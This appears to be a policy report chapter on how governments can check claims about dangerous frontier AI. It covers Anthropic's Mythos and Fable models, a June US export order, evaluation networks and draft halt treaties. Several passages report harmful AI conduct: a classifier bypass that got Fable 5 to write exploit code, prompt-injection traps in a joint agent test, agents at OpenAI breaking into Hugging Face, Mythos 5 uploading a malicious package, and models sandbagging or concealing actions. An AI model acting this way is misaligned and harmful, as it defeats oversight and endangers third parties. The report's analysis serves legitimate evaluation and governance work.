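Anthropic said Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It described three that the software's maintainers had already fixed, which any competent programmer could look up. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

For some unfixed flaws, Anthropic published only a hash, a short code computed from a document. The hash does not reveal the contents, but if Anthropic later releases the document, readers can recompute the hash and confirm that the text is unchanged. A matching hash does not prove that a flaw is serious or that the model found it unaided. Still, a state that had to keep its evidence for a halt secret could publish a hash of the dossier, so that it could not quietly improve the dossier later.

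Very few governments could test the model. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that *Politico* spoke to officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe, and only Germany's confirmed it was talking to Anthropic about Mythos. The Germans learned something about how the model worked but could not run it.

Britain could see evidence about Claude Mythos Preview because its AI Security Institute tested the model. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. The institute also used the 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network that it later gave to Kimi K3. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole attack, which it did in three of ten attempts, and it completed 22 steps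 on average. It failed a second simulation, built around industrial equipment. Both simulations were easier than real networks, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

A month later the institute tested a newer version, which finished the corporate attack in six of ten attempts and the industrial one in three, according to Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026). Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) offers an explanation for the jump. Mythos Preview had two versions, an early one about as good at hacking as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and a much stronger one that went to Anthropic's partners. The British institute's first results therefore seem to describe a weaker model than the partners were using. If so, a government that relied on the British report in April would,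 through no fault of the testers, have underestimated the danger.

Epoch, an independent research group, combined about fifteen hacking tests and estimated that the stronger version was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting flaws (plausible range three to thirteen months). It was less sure that Mythos was much better than older models at finding flaws. Serious flaws recorded at 21 large organisations were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. But Anthropic was giving its partners up to $100 million of free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already checked, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

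Any foreign ministry could read Epoch's analysis and follow its reasoning, but it could not rerun the tests on Mythos. Most of the scores came from AI companies or from testers those companies had given access.

### Access for fifteen countries

On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says this followed weeks of discussion with its partners and the US government. TechRadar's *EU to talk with Anthropic over access to Mythos AI Model* notes that American officials had blocked an earlier attempt at wider distribution on security grounds.

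Anthropic did not name the countries. The *Financial Times* list, reproduced in Business Today's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos access to India* (2026), has Australia, Canada, India, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and eight European states. It includes no country in Africa or Latin America.

Most of the new partners were companies that run power, water, health or communications systems, and they were supposed to look for security flaws in their own software. The flaws they find tell them something about the model's strength, but they have not run a controlled test and may have no reason to tell their governments. A few public bodies also gained access. The Japanese government had it by early June, according to Asia News Network's *Japan given access to Anthropic’s Mythos to boost cyber defence* (2026). ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, was about to become the first EU body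 with access, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

When Anthropic signed an agreement with Australia, it said that early access had helped governments with safety institutes, such as those of the United States, Britain and Japan, build "an independent view" of where AI is heading. The view is independent in that officials run the tests themselves, but the company still decides which governments may test, when, and on which version.

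### The order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two products built on the same model. Mythos 5 went to a few partners. Fable 5 went on sale to everybody, with safeguards meant to stop people from using it for hacking. The safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look dangerous.

Researchers at Amazon soon found a way past these safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Bessent and other officials about this, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in The Next Web's *Amazon’s CEO reportedly triggered the government crackdown* (2026). Executives from other technology companies also raised concerns (The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies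 reportedly triggered the government crackdown*). Amazon has invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, so it had a reason not to raise a false alarm, though it also develops competing models.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives the two sides' conflicting accounts of what happened next. An official said the administration had spent hours early on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and provided no further details.

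David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A source close to the company told Fox Business that nobody had refused to fix anything (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Officials quoted in *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) said that Amodei asked for more time and information but did not promise to withdraw the model, which fits parts of both accounts.

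Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 that afternoon. It required the company to obtain a licence before giving Mythos or Fable to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions, according to the Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality at such short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening, including Americans.

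Lutnick relied on two provisions. One lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other lets the department privately tell a company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds it odd that Lutnick cited the second provision for a rule covering every foreigner, and notes that he did not explain which military intelligence uses the models made possible.

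The department had also never treated the use of an AI model over the internet as an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) mentions three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department had said that remote access to software was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department the power that Lutnick had just used. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, partly because it believed the department had exceeded its authority.

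Other governments had no part in this argument, but the procedure affected what they could find out. Such a letter takes effect at once and without public comment, as Lawfare explains. The government did not publish the letter, and outsiders could read it only because Bloomberg obtained a copy four days later. The department also did not need formal agreement from the State Department, whose diplomats would have to answer the allies' questions.

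### The case for the order

On 2 June Anthropic said publicly that models of this class were too dangerous to sell widely without highly robust safeguards, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. A week later it put Fable 5 on sale. Only Fable 5's safeguards kept the public from using the hacking ability of Mythos 5, and an outside team found a way through them within three days.

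Officials could not be sure how much further a skilled attacker could take the same method. The harm from a successful attack on a hospital or power grid may be permanent, while a product withdrawn for a few weeks can be restored. According to Fortune (2026), officials maintained that the method unlocked dangerous abilities. A White House official said they had consulted the National Security Agency about Amazon's findings and felt they had "proof". Another official told *Politico* that the order was "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us" (quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*).

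A second possible reason emerged within days, when Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported that the administration was also worried about an organisation that had gained access to Mythos, though it was unclear which one or how. A restriction on foreigners makes more sense if this was the main reason than if the main reason was a faulty safeguard, since an American criminal could bypass the safeguard too.

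Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, gave Congress a third account in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call." When asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, which had tested the Chinese models. The government does not appear to have published that evaluation. A foreign government judging the order would first have had to guess which of the three explanations to examine.

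### Anthropic's objections

Anthropic complied but called the order disproportionate. It wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the demonstration it had reviewed turned up a few minor, already publicly known flaws that other models on the market could find without any bypass. Testers, including the British institute, had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch without finding a "universal" bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. The company doubted that anyone could build perfect safeguards, and argued that no developer could launch anything if one narrow bypass was enough to recall a model.

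Anthropic later published the results of its own tests in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Several weaker models found the same flaws as Fable 5. Eight others could write the same attack demonstration, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If these results are right, taking Fable offline deprived defenders of a useful tool without depriving attackers of anything they needed. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the White House to lift the restrictions.

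The tests are good evidence that what Amazon demonstrated was not dangerous in itself, but weaker evidence about what else the bypass might have allowed. Anthropic says the bypass exposed no ability unique to Mythos, but only people who had both the method and the model could check this.

Anthropic is also an interested party. It had recently filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, when investors valued it at more than $900 billion, and the order threatened its best product. Much of the public record comes from the company, including the most detailed description of Amazon's report and all of the comparisons with other models. Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI did think that of the old ones, it is a little hard to see how its analysis could have supported the order,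 although strong safeguards can still have a flaw.

A foreign government could have checked the central comparison at little expense. Most of the other models were on sale, and the developer of Kimi usually publishes its models' weights. But it would have needed Amazon's report to know which software the researchers had used and what the model had produced, and neither Amazon nor the government published the report. Iran's supporters on the IAEA Board had complained of the same obstacle.

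### What the order was worth as evidence

Even without reasons, the order was some evidence of danger, because it went against the interests of the government that issued it. It hurt a leading American company and undercut Trump's programme to sell American AI systems to allies, as Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) pointed out. In the earlier invented example, a government's admission about its own company raised a suspicion from 10% to about 69%.

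But this administration had been in a dispute with Anthropic. Earlier in the year it had tried to label the company a "supply chain risk", and Sacks had accused it of stirring up fear of AI to get regulations that suited it. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that Sacks denied any connection between the order and the company's dispute with the Pentagon. If the dispute raised the chance of an unfounded order from 1% to 10%, the same order would raise a 10% suspicion to only 18%. An official in Ottawa or Jakarta therefore could not use the order to judge how dangerous Fable 5 was without also estimating how hostile people in Washington were to Anthropic.

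### Lifting the controls

Anthropic and the government spent the next two weeks going through Amazon's report. Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by its account, blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time. The new classifier also blocks more of programmers' harmless requests.

On 26 June Lutnick wrote again. He had determined that appropriate safeguards were in place, and he waived the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, for their foreign employees and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) noted that everyone else still needed a licence and that Fable 5 remained barred. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* argued that the letter did little to answer the deeper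 questions about the government's approach.

The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June after reviewing its security concerns, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026). Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide the next day. The foreign partners who had gained access to Mythos in early June waited longer, because Anthropic was still working out with the government when to restore their access. The controls no longer applied, so the company was presumably seeking an approval that the law did not strictly require. It may have done so because, as Kessler told Congress in July, companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

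### Reactions abroad

Governments said little in public about whether Fable 5 was dangerous, and most of those that reacted talked about dependence. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) compiled governments' positions two days after the order. It recorded that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had reportedly raised the risk of concentrating AI in too few hands. It listed the European Union and Japan as neutral, though Japanese officials had already spoken of the danger of becoming an "AI colony".

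Commentators in Europe drew a similar lesson. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* connects the episode with European efforts to rely less on American technology, such as the French domestic intelligence agency's decision, announced that June, to replace the American company Palantir with a French supplier. The order gave supporters of that switch a new argument but can hardly have caused it, because a change of that size takes much longer than two weeks to plan.

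No African government seems to have taken a public position. None had been on the list of countries with access, so apart from Fable 5 itself, they had less to lose than Japan or Germany. *The Mythos of Digital Sovereignty* (Jili, 2026), in the magazine *Just Security*, treats Mythos as a question of institutional capacity as well as access.

The European Union had some of the people needed to assess Mythos but lacked access to the model. ENISA, its cybersecurity agency, was still negotiating access when the order came, according to LeoDex's *ENISA negotiates Mythos AI access amid US export controls*. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament had demanded access for the agency. The European Commission had also warned that it would secure access if necessary once its enforcement powers under the AI Act began in August (IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*).

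ENISA began testing Mythos 5 in September, five months after Anthropic first announced Mythos. It got OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of that model's release. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* notes that the Commission would not say whether pressure had helped secure access to Mythos, and that nobody had disclosed which configuration the agency received. This omission is important because there had already been confusion over the two versions of Mythos Preview. The agency also did not receive the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

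Britain came closest to being able to judge the June order for itself. Its institute had measured Mythos Preview twice and had helped attack Fable's safeguards before the launch, so it had its own idea of what the model could do and how hard it was to misuse. Nothing public shows that Washington or Amazon let it see the report behind the order.

Britain's position also proved fragile. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic declined in September to let the institute test Mythos 5.1 before release, which caused concern in Whitehall. The institute has no legal right to demand access to a model.

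Since October, qualified security professionals have been able to apply to Anthropic for one of three access levels covering Mythos 5.1. A government team in Nairobi or Santiago could presumably apply too. Anthropic would decide whether to admit it, and another letter from the US government could end its access the same evening.

Access to a model does not reveal everything either. In September Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had reached the open internet during badly configured tests, and that Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. This was relevant to how dangerous the model was, but ENISA could have tested Mythos for months without discovering it, because the evidence was in Anthropic's records.

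### How close this comes to a halt finding

The June order was one state's decision about who could use two finished models. It did not stop any training, and Anthropic had a newer version of Mythos ready within three months. The officials had to decide only whether one product's safeguards had a dangerous flaw, and the company could fix it in two weeks. A trigger finding would address the broader question of whether AI had reached a forbidden level of ability. If officials found that it had, there would be no such quick remedy, so a mistake would do more harm and last longer.

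The order nevertheless affected customers and governments around the world, while only a few American officials and two American companies knew the grounds for it. That would worry a dependent state most. There was also no agreed scale for expressing the danger. Anthropic later began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a bypass on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how little effort it needs, and how easily people can get hold of it.

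Anthropic has a stake in this scale, since by its own account Amazon's bypass would score very low on the first point. But if the parties to a halt agreement had settled on a scale beforehand, other members could at least ask what score a model or bypass had received and who had assigned it, whereas in June they had only the words "national security" to judge by.

The order also prevented foreign partners from checking the evidence behind it. On 13 June, a partner that wanted to try to reproduce Amazon's result no longer had a model to test. This effect need not have been intentional. A government that sincerely believes a model is dangerous will want to restrict it at once, and doing so cuts off the foreign testers who could tell their own governments whether the belief is correct.

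Lutnick's second letter exempted named organisations from the controls, which shows that a government can restrict a model and still let chosen outsiders use it. As a remedy, a halt agreement could require the source state to let testers chosen by the other members use the model from the first day, at a secure site if necessary, and to show them the report that prompted the restriction.

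## Shared AI assessment: the institutes' network, the UN panel and regional plans

If the other members of a halt agreement are to choose testers, they need people to choose from, and most countries have no testers. The UN's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) concludes that most states, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the strongest models. These states can rely instead on a few shared bodies. The table also includes Britain's AI Security Institute, a national body, because much of the shared work depends on it.

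| Body | Members | Money and staff | Access to unreleased models | Who decides what it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of government AI institutes | Nine countries and the EU | No published budget; members use their own staff | None of its own; each institute makes its own deals | The members jointly |
| International AI Safety Report | Advisers from 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU; over 100 experts | Britain's institute provides the secretariat | None | The chair and authors |
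| UN scientific panel | 40 experts | Gifts from Germany, Japan, Spain and a foundation; 21 people in the secretariat | None | The panel |
| EU AI Office | 27 member states | More than 125 staff, most of whom do not test models | A legal right to test models on the EU market; less clear for models kept in-house | The European Commission |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | One country | About £66 million in 2025–26 | By agreement with developers | The British government |

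### The institutes' network

The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Neither China nor any Latin American country is a member.

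So far the members have agreed mostly on methods. In Seoul in July 2026 they completed their first guidance for outside evaluators, which covers how to choose tests, get a model's best performance and keep usable logs. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) also summarises French advice for testers with little money, which is to decide first which decision the result will inform, then run a light test, and test further only if it shows something. This suits a dependent state, which only has to learn whether any model can do the forbidden thing and doesn't need to rank them all.

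The network cannot make a developer give access to a model, and it has published no rule for overruling a member that wants to withhold a result. NIST (2026) wrote that its centre, the American member, would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions.

### A joint test of AI agents

In July 2025 every member except the United States took part in the network's third joint test. The test covered agents, which are models that use tools such as email or a web browser to carry out tasks by themselves. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report the results in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*.

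Singapore led the first half, which covered fraud and leaks of private information. The testers picked two models without naming them, a large closed one (Model A) and a smaller open-weight one (Model B). Each got the same 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. Some tasks were openly criminal, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless but contained a trap, such as a file with a planted instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. The tools were simulated, so no agent could steal anything.

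Model A passed 46% of the tasks on average, ranging from 33% to 57% depending on the language. Model B passed 23% on average, ranging from 14% to 35%. In the network's previous exercise, described in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), models only had to answer questions, and the best pass rates were about 99%.

The drop is less alarming than it looks because an agent needed competence as well as restraint to pass. It failed if it refused a harmless task, and on some tasks it failed if it could not get the tools to work. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks ended in execution failures. A low score therefore doesn't show how dangerous a model is, and a more capable model could score higher and be more dangerous. Each agent also tried each of the 156 tasks only once, so chance alone could move a 46% score by about eight points either way and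 may explain many of the differences between languages.

People from the institutes graded the runs, and so did two other AI models. The better AI judge disagreed with the humans on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. The AI judges were usually more lenient than the humans. For example, they classed as harmless a request for an agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one. In Mandarin, however, both were stricter.

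Human graders also disagreed with each other. They had to decide, for example, whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without anonymising it. Some graders gave doubtful cases a pass or a fail, while others marked the same cases as impossible to assess.

The AI judges did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. If Kenya's government used them to save money, it would get some of their least reliable grades in Kiswahili, its national language.

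Britain led the second half, on hacking. With Australia and the EU's AI Office, it gave two open-weight models 119 puzzles from two public collections, with ten attempts at each, and then changed one setting at a time. The success rate depended most on which collection the puzzles came from. Rewording the instructions or removing one of the tools made no significant difference, and doubling the amount of text a model could process hardly helped.

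Luck mattered a good deal, though. One model had mixed results on 57% of the puzzles in the easier collection, solving them on some attempts and failing on others, and the other model did on 49%. A laboratory that tried each puzzle once could easily have missed an ability the model had. Uncertainty about the success rate shrank little after five attempts, so testers who pay for each attempt gain little precision by running more.

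Because the models are anonymous, no government can use these results as evidence about a particular company. Seah and colleagues say they wanted to improve the methods. But a halt finding would have to name a model, and its owner's government might well object.

### Who ran the models

Some institutes took part in joint tests without running them. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined the records of all three exercises and found that the institutes leading an exercise always ran the models. In the fraud tests, Singapore ran the models on its own platform and sent the outputs to the others for grading. France and South Korea ran variations of their own.

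Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks, including some on phishing and impersonation, and translated and graded the Kiswahili material. But there is no record of Kenya running a model in any of the three exercises. It could dispute a grade, but it had to trust Singapore that the runs were sound. Canada has no recorded runs either, so national income does not explain the pattern. Adan and colleagues point out that a missing record does not prove that a country ran no models, and that either country may have chosen its role.

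Kenya's institute has permanent staff and a mandate of several years, but no publicly reported dedicated computing. Smaller African projects have managed with little computing. Sunbird AI in Uganda needed about 20 hours on high-end chips for a speech recognition study, and a South African team tested language models with university hardware, some rented computing and no outside funding. Both teams chose their own questions and published their results. Neither tested for hacking or similar abilities, which takes more computing and rarer skills.

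### Two panels that review the evidence

The governments at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England commissioned the International AI Safety Report. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) states that 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser, but the experts who wrote it had full discretion over its content. It makes no policy recommendations. The United States backed the first edition but reportedly declined to back the second, which came out anyway in February 2026.

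*International AI safety report 2026* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, notes that the second edition found models were still improving. According to the second edition, agents could reliably do some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before, a rate of progress that soon puts a yearly report out of date.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is newer and more global. In February 2026 the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint its 40 members for three years, with the United States and Paraguay against. Two members are American and two are Chinese, and the rest include experts from Burkina Faso, Iran, Chile and the Philippines. They serve in a personal capacity and promise not to take instructions from any government.

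The panel reviews existing research and does not test models. The resolution that created it also restricts it to "the non-military domain". That could limit its review of a halt finding about hacking, since a model that can break into a defended network is useful to both criminals and armies, and the panel could assess only the criminal use.

The UN panel's preliminary report of July 2026 describes fast progress. On GPQA Diamond, the science test that CAISI also used, the best score rose from 36% in 2023 to about 95%. On Humanity's Last Exam, which has 2,500 very hard questions, it rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, it rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. The panel took these figures from Epoch AI, the research group that examined Mythos, and Scale AI, an American company in which Meta holds a large stake. The panel warns of leaked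 questions and sandbagging, and adds that models may detect when they are being tested.

Bengio chairs one of the two panels and co-chairs the other, and the UN panel cites the International AI Safety Report for several of its claims, including that assurance of safety rests largely on "developer goodwill". A foreign ministry that cited both panels as independent confirmation would be counting some of the evidence twice.

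The UN panel has shown that it can publish findings a great power might dislike. On 21 September 2026, as world leaders gathered in New York, it released a brief on an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The UN Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) warns that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal their actions. The American government had opposed the panel's appointment but did not prevent the brief's publication. This was a fairly easy case, though, because the incident was already public. If the evidence had been in OpenAI's private logs, the panel would have had no right to see it.

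### What Britain pays for, and what it cannot buy

Britain put £100 million into the forerunner of its institute in 2023. The institute had a budget of about £66 million for 2025–26 and has more than 100 technical staff. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release and with attracting top technical staff despite paying less than companies do.

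Even so, its access depends on companies' goodwill. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. Kelly (2026) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one.

The press reported two reasons why the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back models from British testers. According to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners got the models. That would justify a short delay if a model can find flaws in American networks. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quotes a blunter explanation, "Because they're American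 companies", which would also apply to every future model.

The White House soon dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Access returned after 17 days. Until then, probably the best-equipped foreign tester in the world could not count on seeing a new American model before the public did. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think only legislation would change this. A British law could threaten a company's sales in Britain, but it could not override an order from Washington like the one in June.

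### Regional bodies and regional announcements

The European Union has the only regional body that already tests frontier models and has legal powers over their developers. Since August 2026 its AI Office has been able to demand documents, test general-purpose models on the European market and seek fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. Under the same law, a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts can send the office a formal alert about a dangerous model. Such an alert resembles a trigger finding, though it leads to an investigation rather than a halt. The office also buys outside expertise, and in 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of help with safety testing.

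In South-East Asia, AI assessment is still mostly national. The leaders of ASEAN, the region's bloc of eleven states, agreed in October 2025 to set up an AI safety network, but the network does not appear to have published a test of any model. Singapore's institute does the region's testing. It grew out of a university research centre that the government founded with S$50 million.

The African Union adopted a continental AI strategy in 2024. At a summit in Kigali the following year, African governments called for a $60 billion AI fund and an Africa AI Council. None of this has yet produced a shared testing laboratory. Latin America's best-known joint project, Latam-GPT, is a language model built under Chilean leadership. Its engineers do not currently test other people's models, though they could probably learn to do so fairly quickly.

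The UN panel's second brief, published in November 2026, may help such regions. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports the panel's advice that countries could adapt open models to local needs with rented computing and local data. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* adds that safety protections are easier to get round in some languages with little training data, and that test sets written with native speakers let a country check for this weakness itself. A regional team could therefore contribute from the start, because testers in London are unlikely to try a jailbreak in Hausa or Quechua.

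### What a regional testing team would cost

A minimal team might have 15 people: six engineers to run the tests, four specialists in hacking and biology, two statisticians, two people to organise grading in local languages, and a lawyer to negotiate access. The joint test of agents had 70 credited contributors from nine members, or about eight per member, and many of them presumably had other work.

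The think tank IFP's plan for the American centre budgets $84 million a year for 184 staff, or about $457,000 each including overheads. At that rate, 15 people would cost just under $7 million a year. Canada gave its institute a similar amount, C$50 million over five years, or about US$7 million a year. Salaries would be lower in Nairobi or Jakarta, but people there who are good at this work can also do it remotely for American companies.

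Computing would cost much less than staff. Repeating the joint test's 119 hacking puzzles, with ten attempts at each, would take 1,190 attempts per model. Britain's institute estimated that two Chinese models cost between $1.19 and $46 per attempt to attack its simulated network. At those rates, testing one model would cost between about $1,400 and $55,000, and testing ten models a year would cost at most about $550,000. Most puzzles are shorter than the simulated attack, so the true cost for these models is probably lower, though the strongest closed models may cost more. If grading takes 15 minutes per transcript, one person would need about ten weeks to grade the 156 agent tasks for ten models in one language.

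The total is perhaps $7 million to $8 million a year. Split equally, that is less than $750,000 for each ASEAN member, or about $145,000 for each member of the African Union. The estimate is rough, but money would become the main obstacle for most regions only if the true cost were ten times as high.

Getting access to models would be the main obstacle. The team could easily obtain open-weight models, but it would need an agreement with the developer to test unreleased models or versions without safeguards, and the US government could interrupt that access at any time. A regional bloc could follow the EU and make testing a condition of selling in its market. This would work best for a bloc whose customers the companies did not want to lose, so for now it would probably work better for ASEAN than for Africa.

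### Middle powers as neutral evaluators

Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that Britain's institute act as an "honest broker" on technical questions such as verification, because it has skilled people and belongs to neither AI superpower. Others make a similar case for Singapore, which in 2025 brought American and Chinese researchers together to agree on priorities for safety research. Either arrangement would appeal to a dependent state because it could hear from a capable tester that has no frontier company of its own to protect.

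But the candidates are less neutral than that suggests. Among the network's other members, Britain, Canada and France belong to NATO with the United States, as do most EU states. Australia, Japan and South Korea are also American allies, and the United States named Kenya a major non-NATO ally in 2024. Singapore has no defence treaty with the United States but hosts American warships. None of them is an ally of China. China could reasonably question this group's findings about a Chinese laboratory, and would probably do so even if they were correct.

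The dependence on American models may be the more serious problem, because it affects honest testers too. An institute that publishes a damaging result about an American model may worry about losing access to the next one, even if nobody threatens it. Adan and colleagues cite earlier research on the same pressure among academics who rely on companies for computing. Chinese open-weight models create no similar pressure, since their developers cannot take back what testers have already downloaded. A neutral evaluator might therefore unintentionally criticize Chinese models more freely than American ones.

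Two measures would reduce these problems. The parties to a halt agreement could guarantee the evaluator access for a fixed number of years, whatever it publishes, so that it would have less reason to fear losing access over an unwelcome result. They could also follow the example of nuclear inspectors, who send swabs to laboratories under code numbers, and give graders in several countries transcripts with the model's name removed, so that the graders would not know whether they were judging an American or a Chinese system. Somebody would have to remove remarks in which a model identifies itself, and a practised grader might still recognise its style. The people running the models would know their names, so at least two teams would need to run them, preferably from countries with different allies.

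## Whether great-power evidence makes a halt decision partisan

A halt agreement must settle who receives the graders' scores, even if the graders don't know whose model they are marking. One draft agreement would put the United States and China in charge, while another would start without either country.

### A draft led by the United States and China

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, written at MIRI, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose the full text of a treaty. They define superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks. They would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. The treaty would therefore ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took.

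The ban would apply from the start, so nobody would have to decide whether the conditions for a halt had been met. States that signed would already have accepted that the danger is real. The parties would still need to judge whether anyone had cheated, whether the limits were too loose and whether a permitted run looked dangerous enough to pause.

An Executive Council would make the final decisions on these questions. It would begin with two members, the United States and China, and decide by consensus. MIRI says in its summary that the Council might "perhaps ultimately" consist of just those two. A technical body would do the daily work, but either Council member could veto its decisions.

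Much of the evidence would come from the parties' own intelligence services, along with chip registers, whistleblowers and inspections. The technical body would have to pass everything it received, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments. Other members might get a summary of test results. American and Chinese inspectors would also have to approve every medium-sized training run in writing, so a university in São Paulo might need the consent of both governments to train a fairly modest model.

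Other members would have some rights. Any of them could ask for an inspection of a suspect site or accuse another member, which would have to respond within five days. The Council could invite them to its discussions and show them secret evidence, and it would hold a review conference every three years. But they would have no vote, and the Council could amend the treaty without them. A state could leave with a year's notice, but only once it had given up or disabled its large clusters of AI chips.

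Scher and colleagues defend this arrangement on the grounds that the two countries lead in AI and that a small Council can act quickly. They leave open which other states might negotiate a seat. The arrangement is realistic but awkward, because the Council must approve any inspection of a suspect site by consensus. Only the United States and China could therefore block inspections of their own laboratories.

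The draft also lets any party act on "credible evidence" that somebody is building superintelligence, with sabotage or military force as a last resort. The commentary cites the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent. The Council would review any action afterwards, again by consensus, so a member that had ordered an attack could block criticism of it. One great power could therefore supply the evidence, judge it and act on it, much as the United States did over Iraq in 2003.

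### A draft begun by middle powers

*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* starts from the position of countries that cannot win the race. Its authors think these countries may otherwise resort to a "Vassal's Wager", in which they ally with one superpower and hope it respects their sovereignty after it wins.

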